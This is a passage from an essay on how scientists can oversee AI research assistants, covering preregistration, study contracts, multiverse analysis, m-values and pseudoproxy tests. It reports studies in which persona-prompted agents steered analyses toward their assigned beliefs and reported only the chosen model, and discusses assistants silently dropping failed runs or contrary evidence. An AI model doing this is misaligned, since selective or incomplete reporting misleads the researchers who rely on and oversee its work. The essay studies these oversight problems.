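| 7. Verify and validate | Check the data, the unusual cases and the intermediate results, since code can run cleanly and still be wrong | Mapped results at every stage, tested how to treat missing values, and had one model criticise another's code |
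| 8. Document the process | Record important decisions outside the chat | Kept a log of what they had decided and why, including the weights in the index |
| 9. Use AI for good practice | Let AI do tedious jobs such as annotating code, then review the result | Used AI review to find fixed numbers buried in the code |

King and colleagues state that AI made none of the project's key decisions. This is probably true in the sense they intend, but the line between human and AI decisions is less clear than it sounds. The team worked with AI to write a file that sets out the project's scientific values and how an agent should reason about wildfire resilience. People approved the file, but AI helped word the instructions that later agents followed.

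Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists and sorts their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several of the scientists check an assistant's answers against the original publications. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out. This is harder to check, because looking up every citation in a summary won't reveal a contrary paper that the summary omits. One interviewee asked whether a correct result is enough if the researcher learned nothing from producing it. Ai2 found the interviewees through its earlier survey work and builds research agents itself, so the interviews are better evidence of what careful users want than of what scientists in general do.

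Kansa is the most sceptical of the three, but even he sees good uses for language models, as a processing step and never as an oracle. For example, a model could read thousands of excavation reports and fill in a table of sites and periods, which archaeologists would then analyse with ordinary statistics. They should check the table, or at least estimate its error rate and allow for it in their conclusions. If they check 200 random rows out of 10,000 and find 10 mistakes, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. But that is an average, and the model might be nearly perfect on well-known periods and wrong a fifth of the time on an obscure one, so anyone studying the obscure period needs a separate sample from it.

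King and colleagues, like Kansa, are cautious partly because they think language models reproduce patterns and may not really reason. This is a weak reason for caution, since models keep improving and the wildfire team itself found AI good at catching errors in code. Kansa's other argument doesn't depend on how good the models are. He thinks scientists learn and change their minds during the slow parts of research, with their false starts and discussions, and he wants to protect this "reflective friction" from automation.

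### Dividing up the search for mounds

The division of labour looks simple when the task is to find sites. At Abu Ghraib, field teams visited the places that the neural network had added, so its mistakes led only to a few wasted trips. If an archaeologist then argues that people settled there because of a canal, that is clearly her own interpretation.

This is less simple when she interprets the map as a whole. Suppose a district has 100 large mounds that were towns and 100 low ones that were villages. The network scores each place and gives large mounds higher scores. Someone has to choose the score above which a place goes on the map.

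| | Towns on the map | Villages on the map | Villages as a share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Loose threshold | 95 | 70 | 42% |
| What is really there | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The loose threshold would also mark many places that aren't sites, so a sensible assistant might choose the strict one to save the field teams wasted visits. The archaeologist sees a map on which four sites in five are towns and concludes that people had left the countryside. Visiting every place on the map wouldn't reveal the mistake, because all 110 are real sites. To find it, she would have to walk the whole of some randomly chosen squares of land, including the parts where the network had found nothing.

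Excluding data can have the same effect. If the assistant drops images of land that modern suburbs cover, and the map doesn't distinguish "no sites" from "not examined", the suburbs will look like ancient wilderness. Even before that, someone chose the examples used to train the network to recognise mounds. Messeri and Crockett point out that building such a tool can involve dozens or even hundreds of judgements, which are then hidden behind a number that looks objective, especially to people who didn't build it.

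Even a step as routine as cleaning the data can create the entire finding. Suppose that thirty years ago, ten volunteers each counted 10 birds in a different meadow. Five have since retired and the other five still count 10 birds each, so the file for the latest year has five blanks. If the assistant treats a blank as zero, the total falls from 100 to 50, and the bird appears to have declined by half. If it treats a blank as missing, the average is still 10 birds per meadow, and the data show no decline. An ecologist who sees only the first result might spend months working out whether an insecticide caused the decline, without ever learning that the assistant chose to count blanks as zeros.

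People who favour this approach know about the problem. King and colleagues warn that subtle choices in data cleaning and modelling can alter conclusions, and the wildfire team made deliberate decisions about missing values. People therefore need to make, or at least approve, every choice that could change the answer, whichever stage it belongs to, rather than leave the early stages to the assistant and handle only the last. They can do this only if the assistant tells them about each choice or they find it in the code.

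### Thirteen climate scientists and a first draft

The Atlantic circulation assessment is a rare case in which researchers recorded how experts and an assistant shared the work. It does not follow the strict version of this approach, because the assistant's first draft already contained conclusions.

The work took place over five weeks in November and December 2025. Most of the 13 scientists had long experience of climate assessments, but only a minority had published on this current system. The assistant proposed an outline, which eight of the scientists edited. It then drafted six sections, which the scientists divided among themselves. After the sections were revised, the assistant merged them and four of the scientists checked the result. Buck and colleagues logged 5 hours 17 minutes on the outline, 33 hours 48 minutes on the sections and 7 hours 28 minutes on the final report, a total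 of 46 hours 33 minutes, or about three and a half hours per person.

The participants estimated that such a job would normally take 100 to 200 hours. This may be right, but the study had no comparison group working without AI. The log covers only time in the software, so it may omit reading done elsewhere. The 13 scientists also co-wrote the paper, and some of their co-authors work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes the model.

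To measure how much of the draft survived, Buck and colleagues matched its sentences with those of the final report:

draft sentences whose theme survived = 123 ÷ 131 = 94%

final sentences with no match in the draft = 168 ÷ 288 = 58%

So the scientists kept nearly all of the draft and more than doubled it, but neither figure means quite what it seems to. A sentence counts as surviving if its theme survives, even if its advice changes. For example, the draft recommends refining the statistical early-warning signals that might precede a collapse of the current, while the final version recommends moving beyond purely statistical signals, which tend to give false alarms, to indicators based on physics. This pair counts towards the 94% even though the two versions disagree substantially.

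The 58% figure probably overstates the human contribution. Buck and colleagues call it new human work, but the assistant carried out about 80% of the revisions on the scientists' instructions. When they asked Gemini how much of the revisions' content came from AI, it estimated about a quarter, which they admit is hard to validate.

The content of the scientists' additions is more informative than the amount. Besides toning down the draft's claims about consensus and human influence, they added measurements of ocean heat and water properties which suggest that the current has been more stable than people thought. The assistant had left this evidence out and given a tidier account. Checking citations won't catch this kind of omission, and the group caught it because some members knew the literature.

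It is harder to tell what the scientists missed. A first draft can anchor its readers, meaning that they stay close to its topics and framing without noticing. Four of the 13 thought this had happened, three thought it hadn't, and six were neutral, but people are poor judges of whether they have been influenced in this way. Buck and colleagues are somewhat reassured by how much the scientists added. However, 94% of the draft's themes survived, which could mean either that the draft was very good or that it anchored the scientists strongly. A second group working without a draft would help to distinguish these explanations.

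### Too much to read

These scientists had five weeks to work on one report. The main objection to leaving the conclusions to people is that they will soon have far more to read. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist whom Google DeepMind interviewed, expects scientists to start their working day by reviewing the experiments and analyses that agents ran overnight. If an ecologist sets aside two hours for this, she can spend it all on one analysis or spend five minutes on each of 24. Five minutes is enough to read a conclusion and look at a chart, but probably not to find out how the code treats blanks.

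Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automatic system's output and overlook what the system misses. The best-known evidence comes from flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, in which volunteers with an automatic warning aid missed more of the problems that the aid failed to report than volunteers who had only their instruments. There seem to be no comparable experiments with archaeologists, ecologists or paleoclimatologists reviewing an assistant's work. Messeri and Crockett cite studies showing that people are more likely to trust AI when their workload is high, when the task is difficult, and when they are working outside their own expertise. All three conditions are likely to be common among scientists who supervise many agents.

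Better assistants may make this worse. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* predicts that scientists will pay less attention as AI systems become more proficient, and cites accidents with autonomous cars as a sign of how complacent people can become. A reviewer who reads three analyses a day will find a mistake most days if one in three is wrong, which keeps her alert. If one in a hundred is wrong, she may read for a month without finding any, and checking will come to feel like a formality. The total number of errors could still rise if the assistant produces enough analyses.

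Resnik and colleagues consider the complaint that close oversight is so laborious that it defeats the purpose of using agents. They reply that scientists shouldn't sacrifice rigour and accountability for efficiency, and should treat an agent as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. These priorities are reasonable, but stating them does little to prevent inattention, which people don't choose. The comparison with a graduate student is also limited, because a supervisor has only a few students and gets to know them over several years.

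A better reply is to change the job. *Beyond replacement anxiety* observes that delegating work to AI often turns a researcher into a supervisor who is still fully responsible, and argues that this goes better when people rely on the system selectively and within clear boundaries. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a proposal for specialists in AI validation, whose main task would at least be checking. Resnik and colleagues themselves allow that some routine work, such as carbon dating, might one day become highly automated, which would free attention for claims that are harder to check.

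Scientists could also ask for less. An ecologist who can review one analysis properly each morning could have the assistant run only one each night. This reply deals most directly with the objection, and Kansa, who defends slow archaeology, would probably approve. But it gives up most of the speed that makes assistants attractive, and a scientist who does this will publish less than a colleague who skims all 24.

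## Making every analysis open and repeatable

An ecologist who skims 24 analyses in a morning will miss mistakes, but she or a colleague could still find them later if each analysis came with a full record of how the assistant did it. If the assistant had counted blanks as zeros in the meadow bird data, its written report could easily leave that out, but anyone who opened the code could find it in a line or two.

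Supporters of open research would therefore focus oversight on the assistant's process. When nobody can check whether a conclusion is true, people can still check how the assistant reached it and insist on methods that make certain errors unlikely. Many of these methods come from psychology and related fields, where researchers discovered in the 2010s that many published results did not replicate.

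One cause was selective reporting. Suppose the insecticide has no effect on the birds, and any single analysis has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway. If the assistant tries 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one of them finds an effect is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Analyses of the same bird counts overlap, so the real chance of at least one false positive would be lower than 64%, but probably still well above 5%. If the assistant reports only the analysis that found an effect, its report will look the same as one from a single planned analysis. A reader has to know about the other 19 analyses to judge how strong the evidence is.

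### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration tackles this by setting the analysis in advance. A registry stores a dated copy of the researchers' plan that nobody can alter afterwards. In the bird example, the researchers might plan for the assistant to treat blanks as missing and compare all sprayed meadows with all unsprayed ones. If the report covers only the meadows near large farms, a reader can see that the analysis changed and ask why. There may be a good reason, such as a flood in the other meadows.

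Preregistration works only if the plan is specific and someone compares it with the paper. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, call the evidence for preregistration mixed, and all of it comes from outside ecology and evolutionary biology. The one study they cite that looked at preregistration alone found about the same share of positive results with and without it. Plans were often vague, and researchers often departed from them without saying so. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a software tool for comparing plans with papers, which could at least make unreported changes easier to catch.

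Pick and colleagues find stronger evidence for Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers carry it out and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. In one comparison, 44% of Registered Reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may also choose this format for ideas they are less sure of, so selective reporting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ecologists have rarely used either method. By an informal count, fewer than 1% of studies in ecology and evolutionary biology in 2023 included a preregistration.

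A fixed plan can also be a bad plan. An assistant could register a plan to infer past temperature from the trees on dry ground, follow it exactly, and produce a curve that is labeled as temperature but actually shows rainfall.

### When the excavation is already over

*Introducing Preregistration of Research Design to Archaeology* (2021) criticises "just-in-time" research, in which archaeologists start fieldwork with too little planning and work out their methods as they dig. Preregistration could help. But an AI research assistant will often work on a finished excavation, where nobody can move the trenches or enlarge the sample, and the people writing the plan may already know the results.

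The plan then has to state what they know. *Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) offers a template of 25 questions for such cases. Suppose a team wants to use animal bones excavated in 1990 to test whether the people in the mound village kept more sheep as their canal silted up. Each member would state when they first opened the bone records, which earlier studies of the site they had worked on, and what they had read or heard about the results. If one of them has already seen a table in which sheep bones become more common in the upper layers, testing for that pattern is pointless, and van den Akker and colleagues recommend dropping the test or using different data. Less direct knowledge doesn't rule out the test, but the team should disclose it.

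The team can also hide part of the data from itself. A colleague could scramble the layer labels while the others write their code, or keep half the boxes of bones closed until the plan is final. This isn't always possible. *Guess Who's Back; PAP Again*, a blog post about research with historical data, concedes that some such studies can't be credibly preregistered. A new temperature reconstruction may be one of them, since paleoclimatologists have already seen the earlier curves.

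An AI assistant's developers may have trained it on the excavation report, and nobody can list everything it absorbed, so the question about prior knowledge has no reliable answer. Scrambled labels won't help much if the assistant recognises the site. But an assistant's file access is easier to track than a person's, because software can record every file it opens. People have to remember, and one of the download dates in the template's own worked example is an estimate. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a paper on AI models in biology, shows how strict such records can be. The researchers logged every access to the real outcome data and tied each analysis to its files with hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. They also disclose that the registry approved one of their plans only after they had opened the data.

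### Code without the steps

Shared code lets other people reproduce a result and see the choices behind it, including how the analysis treats blanks. The final code alone doesn't show the analyses the researchers abandoned, so readers need the trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did. Repeating a run may also require the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the developers of 24 research systems had made public.

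| Released or disclosed | Systems out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How the system chose the result it reported | 16 | 67% |
| Seeds or traces | 9 | 38% |

In the survey by Ding and colleagues, developers usually share the code, but most don't share what a reader would need to repeat a run. The survey covers computational research, mostly research on AI itself, with a few systems from areas such as chemistry and materials science for contrast. It therefore can't show how open assistants in archaeology or ecology are. Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the released code still runs.

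That test matters because, although more and more ecology journals require authors to archive their data and code, the results are still poor. *The SORTEE guidelines for data and code quality control in ecology and evolutionary biology* (Pick and Ivimey-Cook, 2026) describes the amount and quality of what authors archive, and the reproducibility of their results, as worryingly low. Archaeology is only beginning to make its research reproducible, according to Karoune and Plomp in *Removing Barriers to Reproducible Research in Archaeology*.

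Ding and colleagues also rank ways of checking a claim in eight tiers. A check ranks higher if passing it is better evidence that the claim is true and if it is harder for an agent to pass without being right. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Tier | What does the checking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A formal proof checker | None likely in these sciences |
| II | A test that a program can run | The code gives the right diversity index for a catch whose index is known |
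| III | A physical measurement or a simulator | A field team finds potsherds on the mound |
| IV | Cited sources | The survey exists and lists the site |
| V | A stand-in score or a model trained to check | A model predicts the mark that reviewers would give |
| VI | Human experts | An archaeologist judges why the villagers left |
| VII | Other agents, or logs | Three agents settle on the same explanation |
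| VIII | The model's own opinion | The assistant rates its own reconstruction as reliable |

A system can have several places on the ladder, because each of its claims may get a different check. In an example from Ding and colleagues, follow-up observations test an astronomy agent's decision about where to point the telescope, but nothing tests its interpretation of the light the telescope collects. They warn that the well-tested claim tends to make the untested one beside it seem more credible, as the potsherds might do for the silted canal.

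The ranking is debatable. It places a model trained to imitate expert reviewers above the experts themselves, which is hard to justify for a question like why a village emptied. But it seems right to rank logs low. A log records what an agent did, and someone still has to judge whether it was a good idea, so openness alone probably isn't enough.

### What nobody can learn from the final report

Even a careful reviewer with the report, the code and the data may lack something essential, which is knowledge of what the assistant was supposed to do. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose that research agents work under a study contract, which a person approves before the work starts. They write it as

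C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π)

Q is the question and the permitted scope of the conclusion, D is the data, A is the set of alternatives the study compares, and M is the set of measures and decision rules. R lists every run the agent should carry out. O specifies the evidence each claim needs, H records who approved what, and Π specifies which changes the agent may make without asking.

For a temperature reconstruction, R might list 40 runs, each leaving out a different group of climate proxies. Suppose 33 runs finish and seven crash. The assistant could average the 33 and write a consistent report, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that seven were missing. The contract requires the assistant to account for all 40. Hashes link the approved plan to the code that ran, so that a later change can be detected. The limits in Q prevent the assistant from presenting a reconstruction based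 on European trees as a claim about the whole planet. The assistant can draft a plan or request an exemption, but only a person can approve it.

Waks and Glocker also give an argument for why reviewing the output can't replace this. Suppose one contract requires the assistant to test its formula on thermometer readings that it left out of the fit, and another makes this test optional. If the assistant skips the test and hands in the same files under both contracts, it breaks the first and satisfies the second. No reviewer who sees only the files, however intelligent, can tell which contract applied.

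They also ran a small experiment with eight pairs of machine-learning study packages. Each pair had one sound package and one with a planted fault. Eighteen language models reviewed the packages one at a time without seeing the contracts. Six of the faults left a visible contradiction, such as a broad claim that rested only on internal tests, and 16 to 18 models flagged each of these. The other two faults were omissions. Only two models flagged the first, and only one flagged the second. A simple program that had the contracts caught all eight faults.

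This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The program also had a rule written for the particular fault, and the models were instructed to abstain if they lacked enough information to decide. Many abstained, and no model declared a faulty package sound. Waks and Glocker wrote all eight pairs themselves, and they say the comparison doesn't show which kind of reviewer is better. The argument about identical files is more convincing and doesn't depend on the experiment.

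A contract for archaeology has to let a team change its plans when it uncovers an unexpected wall. Π is meant to allow this by setting rules for how the plan can change, rather than fixing the plan itself. So far, Waks and Glocker have built only part of the software for it, and only for computational studies.

### Running all the reasonable analyses

*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that readers need to know how a result would change under other reasonable analyses, not what the researcher originally planned. Researchers can show the results of those analyses without having preregistered anything.

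A multiverse analysis does this by running all the defensible analyses of a dataset, or a sample of them, and reporting the spread of results. For the meadow bird, there might be three reasonable ways to handle the missing counts, two ways to treat inexperienced volunteers, four ways to allow for the weather and two definitions of a sprayed meadow. This gives

3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 analyses

A specification curve is a chart of such results. It orders the 48 estimates from the steepest decline to the largest increase and marks the choices behind each estimate underneath. If every steep decline comes from an analysis that includes the inexperienced volunteers, a reader can see this at a glance and ask whether those volunteers overlooked birds. Ecologists who gave the same data to many independent teams found that the spread of estimates can be large.

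Van den Akker and colleagues point out that researchers can still cherry-pick the range of analyses, and that it is difficult to weight the results fairly. Someone who wants to find a decline can add a dozen versions that all treat blanks as zeros. Even in an honest multiverse, counting results can mislead, since 47 poor analyses don't outweigh one good one. Comparing the versions also won't reveal a problem that all 48 share, such as volunteers who stopped visiting the wettest meadows.

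### The same data and opposite beliefs

Multiverse analysis used to be laborious because somebody had to think of and code every alternative analysis. AI agents can now do this with little human effort, which also makes it easy to search for a result one likes. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied both uses in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. Their four research questions come from political science, public health, psychology and biology, and no comparable experiment seems to exist for archaeology or paleoclimate.

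Each AI agent received a persona, a short paragraph describing a scientist's beliefs. On the question of whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, some agents played a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and others played one who wanted much looser laws. All of them got the same survey data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and nobody told them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results between rounds, and then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. Twenty agents played each of two personas on each of four questions, producing 160 reports.

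The agents tended to find what their personas believed. Miao and colleagues compared them with 42 human research teams from an earlier study of the same immigration question. The estimates of human teams on opposite sides of the debate differed by 0.028 on average, meaning 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The agents' gap was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The agents still showed a gap of 0.008 after Miao and colleagues randomly shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real effect.

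The complete logs show how this happened. In the first round the two personas got nearly identical results. When the basic models showed a slightly negative effect, an agent with the anti-immigration persona took this as evidence for its view, while one with the pro-immigration persona suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to adjust for them. Both reactions are defensible, but the agents kept reacting this way, so the gap widened from round to round and again when each agent picked its final model.

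The personas were fairly strong. The agents were told to approach the analysis from the given perspective, and were reminded of it at the start of each round's instructions. An ecologist might influence an assistant much less if she only mentions that she suspects an insecticide.

Reviewers found no major errors in most of the reports. A different AI model passed 137 of the 160, or 86%. People with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the reports, three people to each, and a majority passed 31 of them, or 78%. The reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and judged whether a competent researcher could defend it. They had no way of knowing about the other 99 models. Anyone could have rerun the final script and reproduced the number exactly without learning about those models, because the agents had instructions to include only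 the code for the chosen one.

### How unusual is the reported result?

To detect this kind of selection, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value. The familiar p-value concerns how often a fixed analysis would give such an extreme result on new samples of data if there were no real effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. If t is the reported result, then

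m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

where the shares refer to a stated population of acceptable analyses. A result in the middle of the population has an m-value close to 1, and a result far out in either tail has one close to 0. The doubling is there because a result can be extreme in two directions.

Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the shares with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and one neutral persona, and several agents analyse the data under each. Software logs every model the agents fit, including the ones they discard. An AI reviewer removes the analyses with major errors, and the rest serve as the sample. For the immigration question, the procedure left 4,392 of roughly 6,000 analyses and cost about $100.

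Suppose an assistant reports that the meadow bird has declined by 50%, and Agentic Bootstrap produces 100 acceptable analyses of the same counts. Four of them show a decline of 50% or more, and the other 96 show a smaller decline or none. Then

m = 2 × min(0.04, 0.96) = 0.08

If the researchers had said beforehand that they were only looking for a decline, they could use the single tail and report 0.04. Either way, 100 analyses are rather few. The standard error of the two-sided figure is

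2 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.04

so the true value could easily be 0.03 or 0.15. The uncertainty is probably larger still, because analyses by the same agent resemble one another.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, which is plausible. But people may also use methods that agents rarely use, and these can give unusual results without any selection. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that none of the agents had used.

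The m-value therefore depends on who does the sampling. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the sample with another company's model, and for 93% of the human analyses, the two samples agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05. This is reassuring, although two language models may well omit the same methods.

### A complete record of a wrong answer

An m-value measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that somebody might have run, which can indicate selection but not whether the result is true. In the bird example, the volunteers may have become better at spotting birds over the thirty years, which would have hidden part of the decline. If only four of the 100 analyses correct for this, those four are the best ones, and the reported 50% is right despite its low m-value. Conversely, if all 100 analyses of the trees on dry ground assume that ring width measures warmth, a reconstruction near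 the middle of their results gets an m-value near 1 but is still wrong.

The other methods have the same limit. Waks and Glocker say of their own contracts, "None of this determines whether the science is correct."

Supporters of openness can accept this and reply that an open record makes a wrong assumption much easier to find and fix. If the list of trees and their locations is published, a botanist who knows those hills can object that they are too dry. Even if the objection comes only in 2045, researchers can look up which reconstructions used the trees and rerun each one without them, perhaps in an afternoon. Without the records, they wouldn't know which published curves were affected. Openness therefore helps most when combined with later evidence, because without open records such evidence tends to correct one claim but not the work that relied on it.

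This is a good reply, but it only works if somebody looks. If each of the ecologist's 24 overnight analyses involved 100 models, as in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, she would have 2,400 models to look through in the morning. Software can compare the plan with the code and count the missing runs, so she wouldn't have to read everything. But noticing that the hills are dry takes knowledge that may not be in the record. Archaeologists also have a reason not to publish everything, since looters could use the coordinates of an unexcavated site. They could deposit the full record in an archive open only to other researchers, which would protect the site but leave fewer people able to spot the mistake.

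## Testing and training on questions with known answers

An open record helps only if someone with the relevant knowledge happens to read it. Researchers can also test the assistant itself, rather than check a single report, by giving it questions whose answers they have and it doesn't and seeing how often it gets them right. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on similar questions that nobody can check. Its developers can also use the scores to train it.

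A substitute task is a question that stands in for the one that matters. Scientists already trust their instruments because of how they perform on such tasks. A radiocarbon laboratory can't look up the true age of a burnt seed from the mound village, but it can date wood whose age is known from counting its rings. If those dates are correct, the laboratory's date for the seed is worth believing.

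Scoring against known answers also avoids the main weakness of reviewer approval. In the earlier example of 1,000 temperature reconstructions, 100 had a flaw that no reviewer could see. A program that had the true temperatures could measure how far each curve was from them without detecting the flaw itself, and the 100 would score badly however smooth they looked.

### Inventing a past

Nobody measured temperatures in the year 900, so paleoclimatologists use simulations to test their methods for reconstructing them. In a pseudoproxy experiment, they run a climate model over the last thousand years or so and treat the simulated temperatures as the truth. They add noise to the temperatures at a few places, to imitate records from tree rings or corals, and call the results pseudoproxies. They then apply the reconstruction method to the pseudoproxies for the whole period and the simulated temperatures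 for only the last century or two, to estimate the earlier temperatures. Finally, they compare these estimates with the simulation.

Guillot, Rajaratnam and Emile-Geay (2013), in *Statistical paleoclimate reconstructions via Markov random fields*, used a simple recipe:

P = T + ξ ÷ SNR

P is the pseudoproxy. T is the simulated temperature at one place in one year, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ξ is a random number with the same average and spread, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. They set it to 0.5, which makes the noise twice as large as the signal. If the year 900 was 0.5 units warmer than average and the random number comes out at −0.8, then

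P = 0.5 + (−0.8 ÷ 0.5) = −1.1

and a mildly warm year looks distinctly cold. This may seem unfair to the method, but Smerdon, Coats and Ault (2015), in *Model-dependent spatial skill in pseudoproxy experiments testing climate field reconstruction methods*, put the ratio for typical real climate proxies between 0.25 and 0.5.

Guillot and colleagues used a simulation that runs from 850 to 1980. They gave each method the temperatures for the last 150 years, used it to reconstruct the other 981, and repeated this 50 times with new noise each time. An AI research assistant could take the same test. It would receive the pseudoproxies in ordinary data files, choose a method, write the code and submit a temperature curve.

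### Two scores for a curve

Climate scientists often score reconstructions with the reduction of error (RE) and the coefficient of efficiency (CE). Both compare the reconstruction with a flat line:

RE = 1 − Σ(true − estimate)² ÷ Σ(true − c)²

CE = 1 − Σ(true − estimate)² ÷ Σ(true − v)²

Here c is the average temperature of the calibration period (the years used to fit the formula), and v is the average temperature of the years under test. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 on both. A score of 0 means it did no better than the flat line, and scores have no lower limit.

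Suppose the test covers four years, with temperatures in degrees above or below the calibration average, so that c = 0.

| Year | True | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.04 |
| 902 | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.04 |
| 903 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.04 |
| 904 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.16. The true temperatures average −1.0, which is v. Their squared distances add up to 4.10 from c and to 0.10 from v, so

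RE = 1 − 0.16 ÷ 4.10 = 0.96

CE = 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.10 = −0.60

The reconstruction correctly shows that these years were about a degree colder than the calibration period, and its RE score is nearly perfect for that reason. But it gets the year-to-year changes wrong, and a flat line at −1.0 would have been more accurate.

The two scores can disagree in real tests as well. For the global average temperature, Guillot and colleagues found that a widely used older method had a mean RE of 0.63 but a mean CE of −0.12, and its CE varied widely across the 50 runs. Their own method scored about 0.83 on RE and 0.50 on CE. Reporting only RE could have made the older method look reasonably good.

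These tests can also show where a reconstruction is weak. *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* includes a fairly realistic test, in which the pseudoproxies copy the locations, gaps, seasons and noise of the real records. The reconstructed global temperature followed the simulated truth well (a correlation of 0.8). But skill was much lower before the year 1100, when fewer than 70 climate proxies are available, and the reconstruction underestimated the effect of large volcanic eruptions on the Earth's energy balance. The real reconstruction probably has the same faults, which nobody could have measured without a simulation in which the past is known.

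### What the invented world leaves out

The value of a pseudoproxy experiment depends on how realistic its simulated climate is. Smerdon and colleagues tested four reconstruction methods on simulations from five climate models, and how well the methods did in a given region depended on which model was used. Almost all earlier experiments had used the same two models. Climate models differ in things like how strongly the tropical Pacific affects weather elsewhere, and reconstructions rely on such links to fill in places without data. A method could therefore score well because the simulation has strong links that the real climate lacks.

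The energy-balance study deals with part of this problem by taking the truth from one climate model and building the reconstruction from four others. This tests the method on a world that doesn't quite match its assumptions, just as the real world doesn't. But climate models can share mistakes, and the study still treats such tests as an upper bound on how well the real reconstruction can do.

The noise is artificial too. In the recipe above, the random number is drawn afresh each year and is as likely to push the record up as down, whereas the trees on dry ground would err in the same direction through a run of dry decades. Smerdon and colleagues call their set-up a best case partly because noise in real climate proxies can depend on other features of the climate, last from one year to the next and change over time. Researchers could build rainfall into the pseudoproxies, so that an assistant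 that mistook rain for warmth would get a low score, but only if they already suspected that rainfall affected the trees.

A recent AI reconstruction has the same difficulty, though it uses written records instead of trees. *AI Decodes Historical Chinese Archives to Reveal Lost Climate History* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates rainfall in southeastern China from 1368 to 1911 using written records of floods and droughts. There are no reliable rain-gauge readings from that period. Later readings don't help, because once people had instruments they wrote down millimetres instead of "severe drought". The researchers therefore trained their model on 1,710 years of simulated rainfall and tested it on another 161. To imitate the written records, a program picked out the most extreme events in each 31-year window, at about the rate at which real records survive. The squared correlation between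 the estimates and the simulated rainfall was 0.61 for annual totals and 0.35 for monthly ones, where 1 would be perfect.

Those scores assume that real chroniclers also recorded the most extreme events. One entry from 1851 mentions a winter without snow and an imperial edict cancelling overdue taxes. If local officials sometimes exaggerated a drought to get such relief, the real archive would contain droughts that never happened. The simulated archive has none, so the scores would be the same whether or not officials exaggerated.

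He and colleagues also compared their result with an earlier reconstruction and found a correlation above 0.5 across most of the region. This is somewhat reassuring, but the earlier reconstruction also drew on historical documents and could have inherited the same exaggerations. When they retrained the model on a different climate simulation, the broad results held up, but some spatial patterns changed to resemble those in the new simulation.

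### Hiding part of the real data

Researchers can test a method without inventing data by withholding some real data and using the method to predict them. For a temperature reconstruction, they usually remove a block of years from the thermometer record and fit the formula to the rest. A block in the middle is relatively easy to predict because the formula was fitted to the years on both sides. Predicting the earliest block is closer to the real task of estimating the temperature in a year such as 900, which also lies outside the years used in the fit.

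This kind of test can be weak. *A statistical analysis of multiple temperature proxies* (2011) notes that climate scientists had been testing only the first and last blocks, and it tests many others. It reports that random series unrelated to temperature could predict the missing readings about as well as real climate proxies, provided that each year in the random series resembled the one before.

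Doing worse than a random series doesn't prove that a record is useless. One of the published replies, *Discussion of* (2011), ran the same test on actual thermometer readings with added noise. When noise made up 94% of the variation (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.25), the thermometers also did worse than some of the random series, even though they certainly contained information about temperature. The blocks were 30 years long, and temperature over 30 years is often mostly a slow drift, which a drifting random series can match by luck. Even thermometers without added noise made errors, because they covered only part of the globe.

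Another reply, also called *Discussion of* (2011), used pseudoproxies to compare reconstruction methods that the original paper had treated as about equally good, and found large differences between them. A simulated past can be a thousand years long, so it may reveal differences that a few decades of real readings can't.

Hiding data by location raises similar problems. If researchers hide a random tenth of the meadow bird counts, the assistant can guess most of them from counts in neighboring meadows, which the same volunteer may have made. Predicting the counts for an entire hidden county is harder, and it better tests whether the assistant can estimate bird numbers in places where nobody counts.

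Researchers can test a climate reconstruction by withholding proxy records as well as thermometer records. In each run of the energy-balance study, they withheld a random 20% of the proxies, reconstructed the climate from the rest and predicted the withheld values. On average, the predictions were significantly correlated with the real records over the whole millennium, which extends the check to centuries before thermometers existed. However, the test compares predictions with ring widths and coral chemistry rather than temperatures, so a distortion common to all the trees would not lower the score. The researchers had at least removed tree-ring records that follow drought more closely than temperature, which should exclude trees on dry ground if they behaved in the past as they do now.

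### Forecasts and honest probabilities

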